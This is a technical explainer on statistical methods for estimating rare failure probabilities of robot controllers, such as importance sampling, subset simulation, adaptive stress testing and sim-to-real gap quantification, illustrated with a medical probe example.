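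A q that samples further from its centres is more likely to find other failure regions. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) tests this on a problem with three failure regions. A light-tailed q, which rarely produces extreme values, missed the third region and gave a clearly biased estimate, so the paper proposes a heavy-tailed q. Heavier tails make missing a region less likely, but they don't show that every region has been found.

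Covering a known region takes few runs, but making sure that no region is missing is much harder. If the probe's engineer knew about the loss of contact and centred half the runs there, about 690 runs would give a 10% error for both failures together.

### Enclosing the failures from outside

Deep-PrAE, proposed by Arief and colleagues, estimates an upper bound on the failure probability rather than the exact value. It draws a boundary that is certain to contain every failure and calculates the probability that a scenario falls inside it. If the boundary is larger than necessary, the bound is loose but still valid.

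The certainty comes from assuming orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if a condition causes a fail, any condition at least as extreme in every respect does too. Suppose the force on the probe depends on tissue stiffness and approach speed, and that raising either can only raise the force. If a simulated press with stiffness 3 and speed 2 (in standard units) stays within the limit, every press on softer tissue at a lower speed is also safe. Each safe run therefore rules out failure in a whole rectangle of conditions. Deep-PrAE treats everything outside these rectangles as a possible failure.

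Under this assumption, one safe run with both quantities at 4.9 would bound the overload probability at about one in a million, which would otherwise take 3.0 million failure-free runs. If the robot overloads at those values, the engineer needs more runs to trace where failures begin.

The rectangles leave a jagged boundary with thousands of corners, and importance sampling would need a separate bell curve for many of them. Deep-PrAE avoids this in four steps:

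1. It simulates a first batch of conditions, usually with the help of the cross-entropy method, and labels each one safe or failed.
2. It trains a neural network to separate the two groups, then shrinks the network's safe region until that region fits entirely inside the rectangles.
3. It searches the remaining region for its "dominating points", the most likely failure in each part of the boundary.
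4. It centres one component of q on each of these points and estimates the probability of the enclosed region.

The last step needs only the trained network, so it takes no further simulator runs.

In the two-dimensional problem, this method gave valid upper bounds on probabilities as small as 4 × 10⁻²⁴. It used samples from the first round of the same cross-entropy search that had missed a failure region. For a random walk that had to stay below a limit, the bound was up to 2.5 times the true probability.

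In the most realistic test, a self-driving car followed a human driver whose pedal changed at random 15 times in a minute. Arief and colleagues report that checking whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million took about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain simulation. Smoothing the jagged boundary reduced the number of dominating points from 5,644 to 42. Plain simulation never produced a crash in this test, so there is no independent estimate of how loose the bound was.

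The monotonicity assumption has reasonable support for the car. Arief and colleagues plotted crashes against pairs of pedal actions, taken from five of the 15, and the plots looked monotone, though they don't cover all combinations. For the probe, slower isn't always gentler, because friction can make a slow joint jerk forward. A learned controller can add other exceptions. If it trained on soft and very stiff phantoms, it may handle both well but press too hard on something in between. Arief and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't apply to systems that aren't monotone.

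### Mixing in ordinary runs

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, make no assumption about the shape of the failure region. They draw a share α of the runs from a distribution s that concentrates on suspected failures, and the rest from the operating distribution:

q(x) = α s(x) + (1 − α) p(x).

Since q(x) is never smaller than (1 − α)p(x), no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With α at 0.5, the largest possible weight is 2, so an unexpected failure can no longer have a weight of 10¹⁴. Statisticians call q a defensive mixture. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) combines such a mixture with cross-entropy updates to test language models.

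Defensive mixing requires relatively few extra runs if the engineer only wants a precise estimate. For the probe, it raises the number of runs needed for a 10% error from 540 to about 1,200. But only 600 of those are ordinary runs, and there is a 0.2% chance that at least one of them includes a loss of contact, so a sample this small is very unlikely to reveal a missed region, even with the weights capped.

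A valid upper bound has to allow for failures that the sample didn't contain. Dietrich and colleagues derive one from an empirical Bernstein inequality, which bounds an average using the variance in the data and the largest value that any item could have. With probability at least 1 − β,

P ≤ Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3(1 − α)(N − 1)).

Z is the importance sampling estimate and V is the variance of the weighted outcomes. The middle term is small when s matches the failures well. The last term depends only on the number of runs, the confidence level and α, so it remains even if V is zero.

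They tested the bound on sets of starting states that a simplified model had classified as safe. In the first test, a car with adaptive cruise control had to avoid hitting the car in front. In the simplified model, the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, but in the simulation it could brake at only 3. To find the failures, the program fitted a Gaussian process to the results so far and mostly tested new starting states near the estimated boundary between safe and unsafe ones. The true failure probability was 0.00845. As N grew, the gap between the new bound and this value shrank roughly as 1/N, compared with roughly 1/√N for an ordinary binomial bound. Changing α made little difference.

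In the second test, a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables had to stay within a range of heights. After a million runs, with β at one in a million and α at 0.15, the new bound was 0.0138 and the binomial bound was 0.0143. The true value was about 0.0137. Dietrich and colleagues' bound was tighter even though their suspected region missed some of the failures. However, both systems failed about once in a hundred runs, ten thousand times as often as the probe.

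### The price of a guarantee

For rare events, the last term of the bound dominates. With α at 0.5 and 95% confidence, it is

7 × ln 40 × 2 / 3N ≈ 17.2/N,

compared with 3.0/N for a failure-free binomial test. To claim one in a million, the mixed method therefore needs at least 17.2 million runs instead of 3.0 million plain ones. Making α smaller helps only up to a point, because the term can't fall below 8.6/N.

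The comparison changes if the bound has to lie close to the true failure probability. Suppose the probe really does fail once in a million presses, and the engineer has the good proposal with its mean at 4.75. A typical test at 95% confidence then needs:

| Upper bound wanted | Mixed sampling | Plain simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the true value | 17 million runs | 6 million runs |
| 10% above it | 170 million runs | 300 million runs |
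| 1% above it | 1.7 billion runs | 27 billion runs |

A safety claim rarely needs a bound within 1% of the true value. A bound that tight would help when comparing two controllers with similar failure rates, or when a controller only just meets its target.

With 17 million runs, the mixed method's own estimate would have an apparent error of about 0.1%, but the bound is still twice as high because s may not cover every failure. A better q can't close this gap. If the operating distribution is divided into a million equally likely parts, q must give at least one of them a probability of one in a million or less, because its probabilities add up to 1. If the robot fails in exactly that part, q finds the failures no faster than plain simulation does, and 3.0 million runs still have about a 5% chance of missing them. Without an assumption about where failures can lie, a guarantee therefore needs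 on the order of 1/P runs.

That may be practical for the probe. At 0.4 seconds per run, 3.0 million runs take two weeks on one processor, so an engineer with a fast simulator may not need importance sampling. For a failure probability of one in a billion, the same processor would need 38 years. The engineer then has to justify an assumption that rules out failures under most of the conditions where they could occur. Known physics can help, for instance by showing that stiffer tissue always produces a higher force at the same depth. But the controller chooses the depth, so the assumption has to hold for the controller too.

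## Splitting, failure search and near misses

Importance sampling needs a proposal distribution that already makes failures more likely. Splitting, also known as subset simulation, approaches failures in stages. The engineer has to supply a measure of how close each run came to failing, such as peak force for the probe.

### Splitting in stages

Splitting writes the failure probability as a product of larger probabilities:

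P = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁).

F₁ means that the peak force passes a low threshold, F₂ that it passes a higher one, and Fₘ is the overload itself. For the probe, the program works as follows:

1. It simulates 1,000 presses under the operating distribution and keeps the 100 with the highest peak force. The lowest force among these 100 becomes the first threshold.
2. It starts from each of the 100 presses and makes nine small changes to the conditions, one after another, simulating a press each time. This gives 1,000 presses above the threshold.
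3. It keeps the highest 100 of these, which sets the next threshold, and repeats until the threshold reaches the overload limit.
4. It multiplies the shares together, 0.1 for each completed level and the share of overloads for the last.

With plenty of runs, the thresholds would lie at 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. Six levels, each with a conditional probability of 0.1, give an overall probability of one in a million. The first level takes 1,000 runs and the other five take 900 new runs each, for a total of 5,500.

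The changes in the second step must not distort the operating distribution. If x is the force in standard units, the program can try

x′ = 0.8x + 0.6z,

where z is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, this rule leaves the normal distribution as it was. If the new press falls below the threshold, the program discards it and counts the old press again. Statisticians call this kind of sampling Markov chain Monte Carlo.

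*Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) gives the approximate relative error for m levels with N runs each, where every level keeps a share p₀:

relative error = √(m(1 − p₀)(1 + c)/(Np₀)).

The 1,000 presses at each level descend from 100 presses, and some are exact copies, so their results are correlated. The factor c measures this correlation. If all the presses were independent, c would be 0 and the error for the probe would be 23%. If c is 3, 1,000 presses carry as much information as 250 independent ones, and the error doubles to 46%.

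The errors are also lopsided. In *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, Breitung (2017) repeated a standard example 500 times and found that the estimates were far from normally distributed, although their logarithms were close to normal. An error of 46% is therefore better read as a factor of about 2.4 in either direction, at 95% confidence.

Plain simulation would need 4.6 million presses to reach the same error. Splitting's advantage grows as failures get rarer. If the failure probability drops from one in a million to one in a billion, splitting needs nine levels and about 2.2 times as many runs, provided the correlation gets no worse, while plain simulation needs a thousand times as many.

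### A misleading distance to failure

Splitting discards 90% of the runs at every level, so with a poor measure of closeness to failure, it can discard the runs that lead to most of the failures. Breitung constructed an example with two random quantities, both in standard units, where the system fails if the first exceeds 4 or the second exceeds 5. The first cause accounts for about 99% of failures. But the measured distance to failure drops quickly as the second quantity rises from 0 to 2, and hardly drops at all as the first rises from 0 to 3.5, so the runs that look closest to failure early on are heading for the rarer kind.

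*Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) reports 10,000 runs of splitting on this example, with 1,000 samples per level. The average estimate was 3.21 × 10⁻⁵, close to the true 3.19 × 10⁻⁵. But the relative error was 192%, and a typical estimate was off by a factor of about 36, so a team that runs the analysis once should expect an error of about that size.

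The remedy divides the conditions into groups by direction and gives each group its own threshold, so that the search doesn't drop any direction early. With slightly more runs, the typical error fell to a factor of about two. The method did no better than ordinary splitting when the dividing line put the main failure region and much of the rarer one on the same side, so the engineer still needs some idea of which failures to separate.

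*Branching Subset Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2022) attributes such trouble either to the shape of the input space or to the distance measure itself. Plain simulation doesn't have this weakness, because its accuracy doesn't depend on the shape of the failure region or the number of variables (Beck and Zuev, *Rare Event Simulation*, 2015).

### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replace the hard thresholds with gradual ones. Let s(x) be the safety margin left in run x, with failure at zero. Every failed run gets a weight of 1, and a safe run gets

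exp(−βs(x)).

At β = 0 all runs count equally, and raising β moves the weight towards failures. At each stage the program sets the next β and resamples the runs by weight. It then changes their conditions by following the slope of s(x), which leads towards failure more often than random changes would. It also trains a normalizing flow, the reversible network described earlier, to make the distributions at successive stages more alike, so that the ratio between them is easier to estimate. The failure probability is the product of these ratios and a final correction for runs that still haven't failed.

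Sinha and colleagues gave every method the same budget for each task, between 50,000 and 100,000 simulator calls. The table converts their results over ten trials into relative errors:

| Task | Failure probability | Plain simulation | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable test function | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 7% |
| Car climbing a hill | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
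| Rocket landing, first design | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, second design | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing car, first controller | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing car, second controller | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

On the hill, splitting did worse than plain simulation because the failure region had a very irregular shape. Other researchers had formally verified the controller, a neural network, proving that it reaches the required score from every starting position in a given range if the car starts at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting speed, the controller failed about once in 60,000 attempts.

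The two racing controllers had almost the same average reward, 903 and 899, but one failed about 2.6 times as often as the other. These failure rates are rough because they come from 2 million plain runs, in which the better controller failed only about 19 times. For the same reason, the last two rows include only the scatter between trials and would not show a constant bias.

The method needs the slope of the safety margin, which many simulators can't supply. For the racing cars, Sinha and colleagues estimated it with a Gaussian process fitted to earlier runs. Their error formula assumes that sampling has run long enough to reach all the important regions. If it has missed one, the error calculated from the runs can still look small, as with importance sampling.

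### Learning the distance from data

For some failures, nobody knows what to measure to tell how close a case is to failing. A probe that catches on a rib may show an ordinary force until it catches. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns a measure of closeness from examples. A neural network turns each case into a list of numbers, and a simple geometric score measures how close the case is to known failures. Splitting proceeds as usual, with this score in place of the force.

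SCARCE was tested on a network that reads handwritten digits, where failure meant that a small disturbance of the image changed the network's answer. The average failure probability was 0.40%. SCARCE's estimates were off by about 0.001 percentage points on average, while ordinary splitting estimated the probability at 0.96%. The comparison is weak evidence about rare events, since these failures were 4,000 times as common as the probe's overloads.

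Their other test concerned prompts that trick a language model into giving unsafe answers. They made the event rare by assuming, for example, that only one user in 1,000 attacks the model. The estimates came within 2.6% of a reference value, but that value was uncertain by about 28%. For a different style of attack, the error was about 42% until they recalibrated the method with new labelled data, which reduced it to 2.9%.

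Using SCARCE on the probe would require examples of overloads, but the finished controller produces only one per million presses. The theoretical guarantee is also of limited use for safety. With 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability, but even an estimate of zero would satisfy that condition. A safety claim needs a limit on how far the estimate can fall below the true probability.

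### Searching for a single failure

Falsification is the search for a permitted condition that makes the robot break a stated requirement. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), this is easier than proving that no such condition exists, because the search needn't be exhaustive and requires fewer assumptions about the controller. A typical program simulates a run, measures how close the robot came to breaking the requirement, and adjusts the conditions to bring the next run closer.

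A search like this may return a failure that would almost never happen, such as a patient with tissue ten standard deviations stiffer than average. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

maximize P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E,

where s₀ to sₜ are the states of the simulation, a₀ to aₜ are the disturbances, and E is the set of failures. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, solves it by reinforcement learning. The learner controls the disturbances and earns a reward for causing likely failures. He applied it to a prototype system for preventing collisions between aircraft. A second version looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which could help to check whether retraining a controller has introduced a new fault.

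Two controllers can have very different failure rates even when their most likely failures are equally likely. Suppose one controller overloads only if the disturbance at one particular moment exceeds 4.75 standard units, and another overloads if the disturbance at any of 100 moments does. The second fails about 100 times as often. In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino propose estimating the failure rate by importance sampling, with the learned disturbances as the proposal distribution.

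Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that adaptive stress testing tends to find failures that no controller could have avoided, and to find the same kinds repeatedly. For the probe, an unavoidable failure might occur when a patient suddenly sits up. When Corso and colleagues added knowledge about driving to the search, it found a wider range of failures.

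Some failures found in a search may come from the simulator. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, tested more than ten robot controllers and found frequent cases in which the robot put an object in place and the simulator then threw it out. The benchmarks' own scripted demonstrations failed in the same way. The paper's program flags objects that start moving faster than gravity or the robot's touch can explain, and reruns the episode with one simulator setting changed. A search for high contact forces needs a check like this, because a false contact might produce the highest force.

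A search can also mislead if it varies related conditions independently, because it can report a failure on a combination that never occurs. *ROBOGATE*, for example, varies an object's mass and size independently, although large objects are usually heavier.

### Failure predictors trained on weaker controllers

Uesato and colleagues had no graded measure of danger to guide a search, because each simulated episode either failed or didn't. Their final humanoid controller fell once in 110,000 episodes, far too rarely to train a network to predict falls. Versions from earlier in training had fallen much more often, and the training procedure had already recorded each episode's starting condition and outcome. The researchers used those records to train a network to predict failure from the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of random exploration.

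To find a failure, the program draws many starting conditions from the operating distribution and simulates only the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure rate, it uses the predictor for importance sampling, choosing each start in proportion to how often it occurs times the square root of its predicted risk. The square root keeps starts that look safer in the sample. The program chooses a start with a 1% predicted risk a tenth as often as an equally common start with a 100% predicted risk, instead of a hundredth as often.

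| Task | With predictor | Random testing |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, driving | 5 episodes | 1,000 episodes |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 33 episodes | 110,000 episodes |
| Estimate the rate within a factor of 3, driving | 750 episodes | 11,000 episodes |
| Estimate the rate within a factor of 3, humanoid | 15,000 episodes | 510,000 episodes |

The first two rows give medians over five controllers, and the last two apply at 95% confidence. The savings are factors of about 200 and 3,100 for finding a failure, but only about 14 and 34 for estimating the rate, since a rate estimate has to account for every kind of failure. The gain in computing time is also smaller than the first two rows suggest. Finding a fall took 77 hours with random testing and 76 minutes with the predictor, including 70 minutes to train it, which is 61 times faster.

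This method assumes that the old and new controllers fail in related ways. The predictor can misjudge how often the new controller fails without harming the search, which depends only on the relative risk of different starts. But if early versions of the probe controller overload on stiff tissue, and the final version has learned a faster approach that overloads on soft tissue, the search will focus on the wrong patients. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach isn't enough in such cases.

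Researchers also reran every starting state that had caused a failure during training. One humanoid controller no longer fell from any of those states but still fell from others.

One suggested safeguard is to run random tests alongside the predictor and use the random result if it contains several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but if the controller fails once in a million episodes, the random tests would probably contain no failures. The best evidence that the predictor had not missed a large group of failures was that its estimates agreed with the results of 5 million random episodes of driving and 20 million of the humanoid, but a team that could run that many on its own controller would hardly need the predictor.

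### When a search finds nothing

If a controller completes 3,000 random presses without a failure, the result supports an upper bound of one in 1,000 on its failure rate. The same result does not support that bound if a search chose the presses, because they may all have been on stiff tissue while the controller fails on soft tissue.

A clean search can still be good evidence if the team knows how often the search finds faults that exist. Suppose the team thinks there is a 10% chance that the controller has a serious fault, and the search finds 90% of such faults. After a clean search, the chance of a fault falls to

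0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%.

If the search finds only half of them, the chance is still 5.3%. The team could estimate the detection rate by planting faults in the controller or running the search on older versions with known faults. Either way, the team has to assume that an unknown fault would be about as easy to find as the known ones.

We learn little about a robot's safety from finding one failure if the robot works in a varied environment. Sinha and colleagues consider it trivial to show that a car in city traffic can fail, so they estimate how often it does.

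### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value theory can use records from the real robot, without a simulator. The team picks a high threshold u below the failure limit and treats every press above it as a near miss. For many distributions, the forces above a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X > x | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ describes how far near misses typically go beyond u, and the shape ξ describes how quickly the tail thins out. If ξ is positive, very large forces remain fairly likely. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−(x − u)/σ). If ξ is negative, the force cannot exceed u + σ/|ξ|. To get the failure probability, the team sets x to the failure limit and multiplies the result by the share of presses above u.

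Suppose the probe makes 50,000 presses in a year and the team sets u at 2.33, which about 500 presses exceed. They exceed it by 0.34 units on average. With 500 near misses, the 95% uncertainty in ξ is about ±0.08, which leaves a wide range of predictions:

| Shape ξ | Predicted overload probability |
|---|---|
| −0.17 | 0 |
| −0.09 (best fit) | 0.5 in a million |
| −0.01 | 6.5 in a million |

The true value in the model is 1.0 in a million. A year of data can't distinguish a robot that never overloads from one that overloads more than six times as often as claimed. A lower threshold would give more near misses, but the Pareto formula would fit them less well.

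Road-safety researchers apply the theory to intersections. They film the traffic and measure the time between one vehicle leaving a point and another reaching it. A gap of zero means a collision. Suppose the cameras record 200 gaps of less than one second each month, and a fit to how far they fall below one second gives ξ = −0.2 and σ = 0.25 seconds. The chance that a near miss becomes a collision is then (1 − 0.2/0.25)⁵, or 0.032%, which predicts about 0.8 collisions a year. Researchers can check that prediction against several years of crash records from the same intersection, but a new robot has no such record of overloads.

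The extrapolation also assumes that failures are more extreme versions of the near misses. Breitung warns that this can be wrong, just as a metal under load stretches in proportion to the force only up to its elastic limit. He also tried splitting on a problem with two quantities, one of which follows a normal distribution up to 3.5 and has a much heavier tail beyond that. The samples moved towards failures caused by the other quantity, which are hundreds of times less likely than those caused by the heavy-tailed one.

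Suppose the probe's near misses all come from stiff tissue, but once in 100,000 presses the force sensor freezes and the controller keeps pushing until it overloads the patient. This adds 10 overloads per million presses, ten times as many as stiff tissue causes. There is a 61% chance that the sensor never freezes during a year of 50,000 presses, and the forces recorded in such a year would be the same if the sensor could not freeze at all. The team would have to learn how often sensors freeze from the sensors' service records.

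## From the simulator to the real robot

Importance sampling and splitting estimate how often a controller fails in a simulator. More runs make that estimate more precise, but they can't correct for differences between the simulator and the real robot, which engineers call the simulation gap.

### Changing only the tail

So far the peak forces in the probe example have followed a normal distribution. Suppose that they really follow a Student t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails, rescaled to the same mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1. The unscaled t distribution has a variance of 5/3, so the limit of 4.75 corresponds to

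4.75 × √(5/3) ≈ 6.13

on its own scale. The area beyond that point is about 8.4 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ for the normal distribution. A robot that makes 50,000 presses a year would overload about 42 times a year instead of once in twenty years.

An engineer who simulates normal forces would still report a failure probability of one in a million, with a sampling error of 10% after 540 well-chosen runs and 1% after 54,000. Both estimates are about 800 times too low.

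Could real presses expose the mistake? In 300 of them, a team should expect this many above each level:

| Peak force above | Normal | Student t |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 4.75 (overload) | 0.0003 | 0.25 |

If the t distribution is correct, there is a 78% chance that 300 presses contain no overload and a 58% chance that none even exceeds 4. It would take about 3,600 presses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one overload.

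A test of the whole sample might well reject the normal distribution, because the t distribution also has a narrower peak. But *Tail models and the statistical limit of accuracy in risk assessment* (2019) explains that such tests assess a model's overall fit, and that statisticians can model the tail separately. Rejecting the normal distribution also doesn't tell the team what to use instead. A t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom gives an overload probability of 170 in a million, a fifth of the figure for 5 degrees, and 300 presses are often too few to distinguish the two. The team should therefore repeat the estimate with several plausible tails and report the range.

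The same problem affects the inputs to a simulator, such as disturbances and sensor errors. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (Huang, Lam and Liu, 2024) studies a failure that occurs when the sum of many random inputs exceeds a limit. If the inputs are light-tailed, the failure usually results from many small shifts, which ordinary data describe well. But a single huge value usually causes the failure when the inputs are heavy-tailed, and the data may contain no value that large.

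In one experiment by Huang and colleagues, failure depended on ten inputs and occurred about once in 100,000 trials. They estimated this probability using only recorded values of the inputs. When the inputs had light tails, a thousand values gave reasonable estimates. With heavy tails, 100,000 values still gave estimates that were far too low, and it took a million to do about as well. The bootstrap, which resamples the data to get an error range, badly understated the uncertainty. Where tails may be heavy, they recommend a sample well above 1/p, where p is the failure probability. For the probe's claim, that means well over a million presses.

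### Where the gap comes from

The shape of the tail is part of the disturbance model, and a simulator can be wrong in other ways too. The table shows what the true overload probability would be with one error of each kind, when the simulator predicts 1.0 in a million.

| Part of the simulator | Error | True probability, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance model | Tails follow the t distribution | 840 |
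| Physical parameters | Stiffer tissue makes every force 5% higher | 12 |
| Missing physics | The probe catches on a rib and overloads once in 10,000 presses | 101 |
| Sensing | The force sensor reads 0.2 newtons low and the controller trusts it | 3.4 |
| Operating distribution | For one patient in 100, the average force is 1 unit higher | 1.9 |

These errors call for different evidence. About a hundred presses would reveal the stiffness error, because the average force rises by 0.25 newtons. They would almost certainly miss the rib, and adjusting the simulator's stiffness wouldn't add it. Finding the sensor error takes a second sensor, because the robot's own records contain the false readings. The last error is in the mix of patients. If the team gets that wrong, the total will be wrong even if the simulator reproduces each patient perfectly.

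One error can also mask another. If the team tunes the simulated stiffness until the forces match a sensor that reads low, the simulator will match the records closely but underestimate the forces on the patient.

### Controllers that use cameras

Sensing errors are especially hard to simulate when the controller uses a camera. A network trained on photographs may fail on different scenes when given computer-generated images. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) avoids generating images by using a perception error model, which takes a few facts about a scene and returns the probability that the real detector would detect the obstacle. The simulated scenes needn't look realistic as long as the model makes mistakes in the same situations as the detector.

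They ran an obstacle detector on real traffic photographs and recorded whether it found each of 37,498 obstacles. They described each obstacle by 14 numbers for its type, position, orientation and how much of it was hidden. They then trained a small neural network to predict from these numbers whether the detector would find the obstacle. Given one obstacle that the detector had found and one that it had missed, the network rated the found one as more likely to be detected about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

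Innes and Ramamoorthy put this network into a driving simulator. A car travelling at 70 kilometres an hour followed another at 15 metres and had to brake when the car in front stopped abruptly. The controller braked only if the error model reported an obstacle within 10 metres. In 10,000 ordinary runs, the car never crashed. They then used importance sampling, with a proposal that made missed detections more likely as the cars got closer. After ten rounds of 100 runs to train the proposal, 52 of the final 100 runs ended in a crash, and the weighted estimate of the crash probability was 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, with a standard error of 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

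No feasible amount of driving could check that figure, and 37,498 obstacles cannot directly support a miss rate below about one in 12,500. The estimate is so small because the simulator multiplies the miss probabilities of successive frames, treating misses as independent. But whatever causes one miss may also cause the next. If glare blinded the detector throughout braking in one run per million, the crash probability would be about one in a million, which is 200 million times the estimate.

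Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their 14 numbers leave out weather, time of day and reflections from the road. Their model also can't represent a detector that reports an obstacle where there is none. They say a core assumption is that the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

A similar model for the probe could describe how the camera's error in locating the skin varies with the lighting and the patient. The team would do better to record these errors over whole presses than frame by frame, because a whole press shows how long an error lasts.

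### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

Another approach treats the simulator as a biased instrument and measures its bias. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, call their version SureSim. It applies prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. For a controller that scores between 0 and 1 on each trial, it works as follows:

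1. The team draws many test conditions at random from the operating distribution, builds a simulated copy of each and runs the controller in all of them.
2. It picks n of these conditions at random and runs the real robot in them too.
3. For each of these n pairs, it subtracts the simulated score from the real one. The average difference estimates the simulator's bias.
4. It adds this average difference to the average of all the simulated scores.
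5. It computes a confidence interval that is valid for any number of trials.

In one experiment, the controller scored 0.246 on the real robot and 0.188 in the paired simulations, so the correction was 0.058. Adding this to the average over all the simulations, about 0.175, gives a corrected score of about 0.23.

Computing the interval in step 5 requires only the smallest and largest possible scores, and the scores don't have to follow a normal distribution. The program keeps a running product for each possible value of the true average, much like the one in the sequential test described earlier. At 90% confidence, it rules out a value once that value's product reaches 10.

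Badithela and colleagues tested two controllers on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One was a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise. They trained it on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, then tested whether it could handle other objects. The other was π₀, a general-purpose robot model that they trained further to put seven kinds of object into a box. Each test used 60 paired trials and between 700 and about 2,100 extra simulations.

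| Controller | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Hardware trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π₀, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

The saving depends on correlation because extra simulations can't reduce the uncertainty in the correction. That uncertainty comes from the 60 differences. If they vary less than the real scores do, the corrected estimate is more precise than one from the real trials alone. When real and simulated scores have the same variance σ² and correlation ρ, the differences have variance

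2(1 − ρ)σ²,

so simulation helps only if ρ is above 0.5.

In the last row, π₀ had an average score of 0.983 on the real robot. It almost always succeeded, so there was hardly any variation for the simulator to predict, and the simulator's errors only added noise. The same would happen with a controller good enough for a hospital, because it would also rarely fail.

The guarantee also assumes that the real and simulated conditions come from the same distribution. In these experiments, the extra simulated objects came from a separate collection, because nobody had thousands of real objects with matching 3D models. Badithela and colleagues removed objects unlike any in the real set, but the two distributions could still differ.

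### Why the correction can't reach one in a million

Suppose the team pairs 60 real presses with 60 simulated ones and sees no overload in either set. Every difference is zero, so the correction is zero and the corrected estimate equals the simulator's one in a million. This agreement is weak evidence for the estimate, because 60 real presses would probably show no overload even if the real robot overloaded once in a hundred presses.

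A real overload either has a simulated counterpart or doesn't, so

real failure probability ≤ simulated failure probability + chance of a real failure that the simulator misses.

If the simulator has missed no failure in n paired presses, the 95% upper confidence bound on the last term is about 3/n, as with any failure-free record. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes 3.0 million paired presses. A team with that many failure-free presses on the real robot could make the claim without a simulator.

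Choosing the pairs better helps only partly. Badithela and colleagues suggest concentrating future real trials where the simulator is least accurate. For the probe, the team could also build phantoms of the tissue on which the simulator predicts overloads. Tests on these phantoms would show whether the predicted overloads are real, but they wouldn't find the rib that was left out of the simulator, because the simulator predicts an ordinary press there.

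### Turning the gap into a safety margin

The peak force on a press contains more information than whether the press failed, so a team can compare real and simulated forces even if no press fails. If the two never differ by more than m newtons, a real overload at 8.8 newtons requires a simulated force of at least 8.8 − m. Allowing for larger differences gives

P(real overload) ≤ P(simulated force ≥ 8.8 − m) + P(difference > m).

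Suppose the largest difference between simulated and real force in 600 paired presses is 0.3 newtons. The simulated force exceeds 8.5 newtons in about 6.1 presses per million. If the difference could never physically exceed 0.3 newtons, the bound would be 6.1 in a million, and pressing 0.3 newtons more gently on average would bring it back to one in a million. But the 600 presses show only that larger differences occur in at most 0.5% of presses, at 95% confidence. The bound must also include that 0.5%, which is about 800 times larger than 6.1 in a million, so the limit of 3/n applies here too.

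Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, use the largest observed difference in this way, but for a single step of motion. They start the robot and a simple model in the same state, give both the same command and measure how far apart they end up. After N independent samples, the chance that a new difference exceeds the largest one so far is at most ε, with confidence

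1 − (1 − ε)^N.

For small wheeled robots, 600 samples gave 99.5% coverage at 95% confidence, and for a four-legged robot, 100 samples gave 97%. The researchers then added random disturbances of up to the measured size to the model and tested controllers on it in hundreds of randomly generated obstacle courses. The chosen controllers succeeded in all 40 further runs on the wheeled robots and all 10 on the four-legged one. On their own, those runs support upper bounds of 7% and 26% on the respective failure rates.

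*Safety-Critical Controller Verification* has the same two-part structure as *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022), which first finds a lower limit on a robot's performance in simulation and then measures how much the hardware differs from the simulator.

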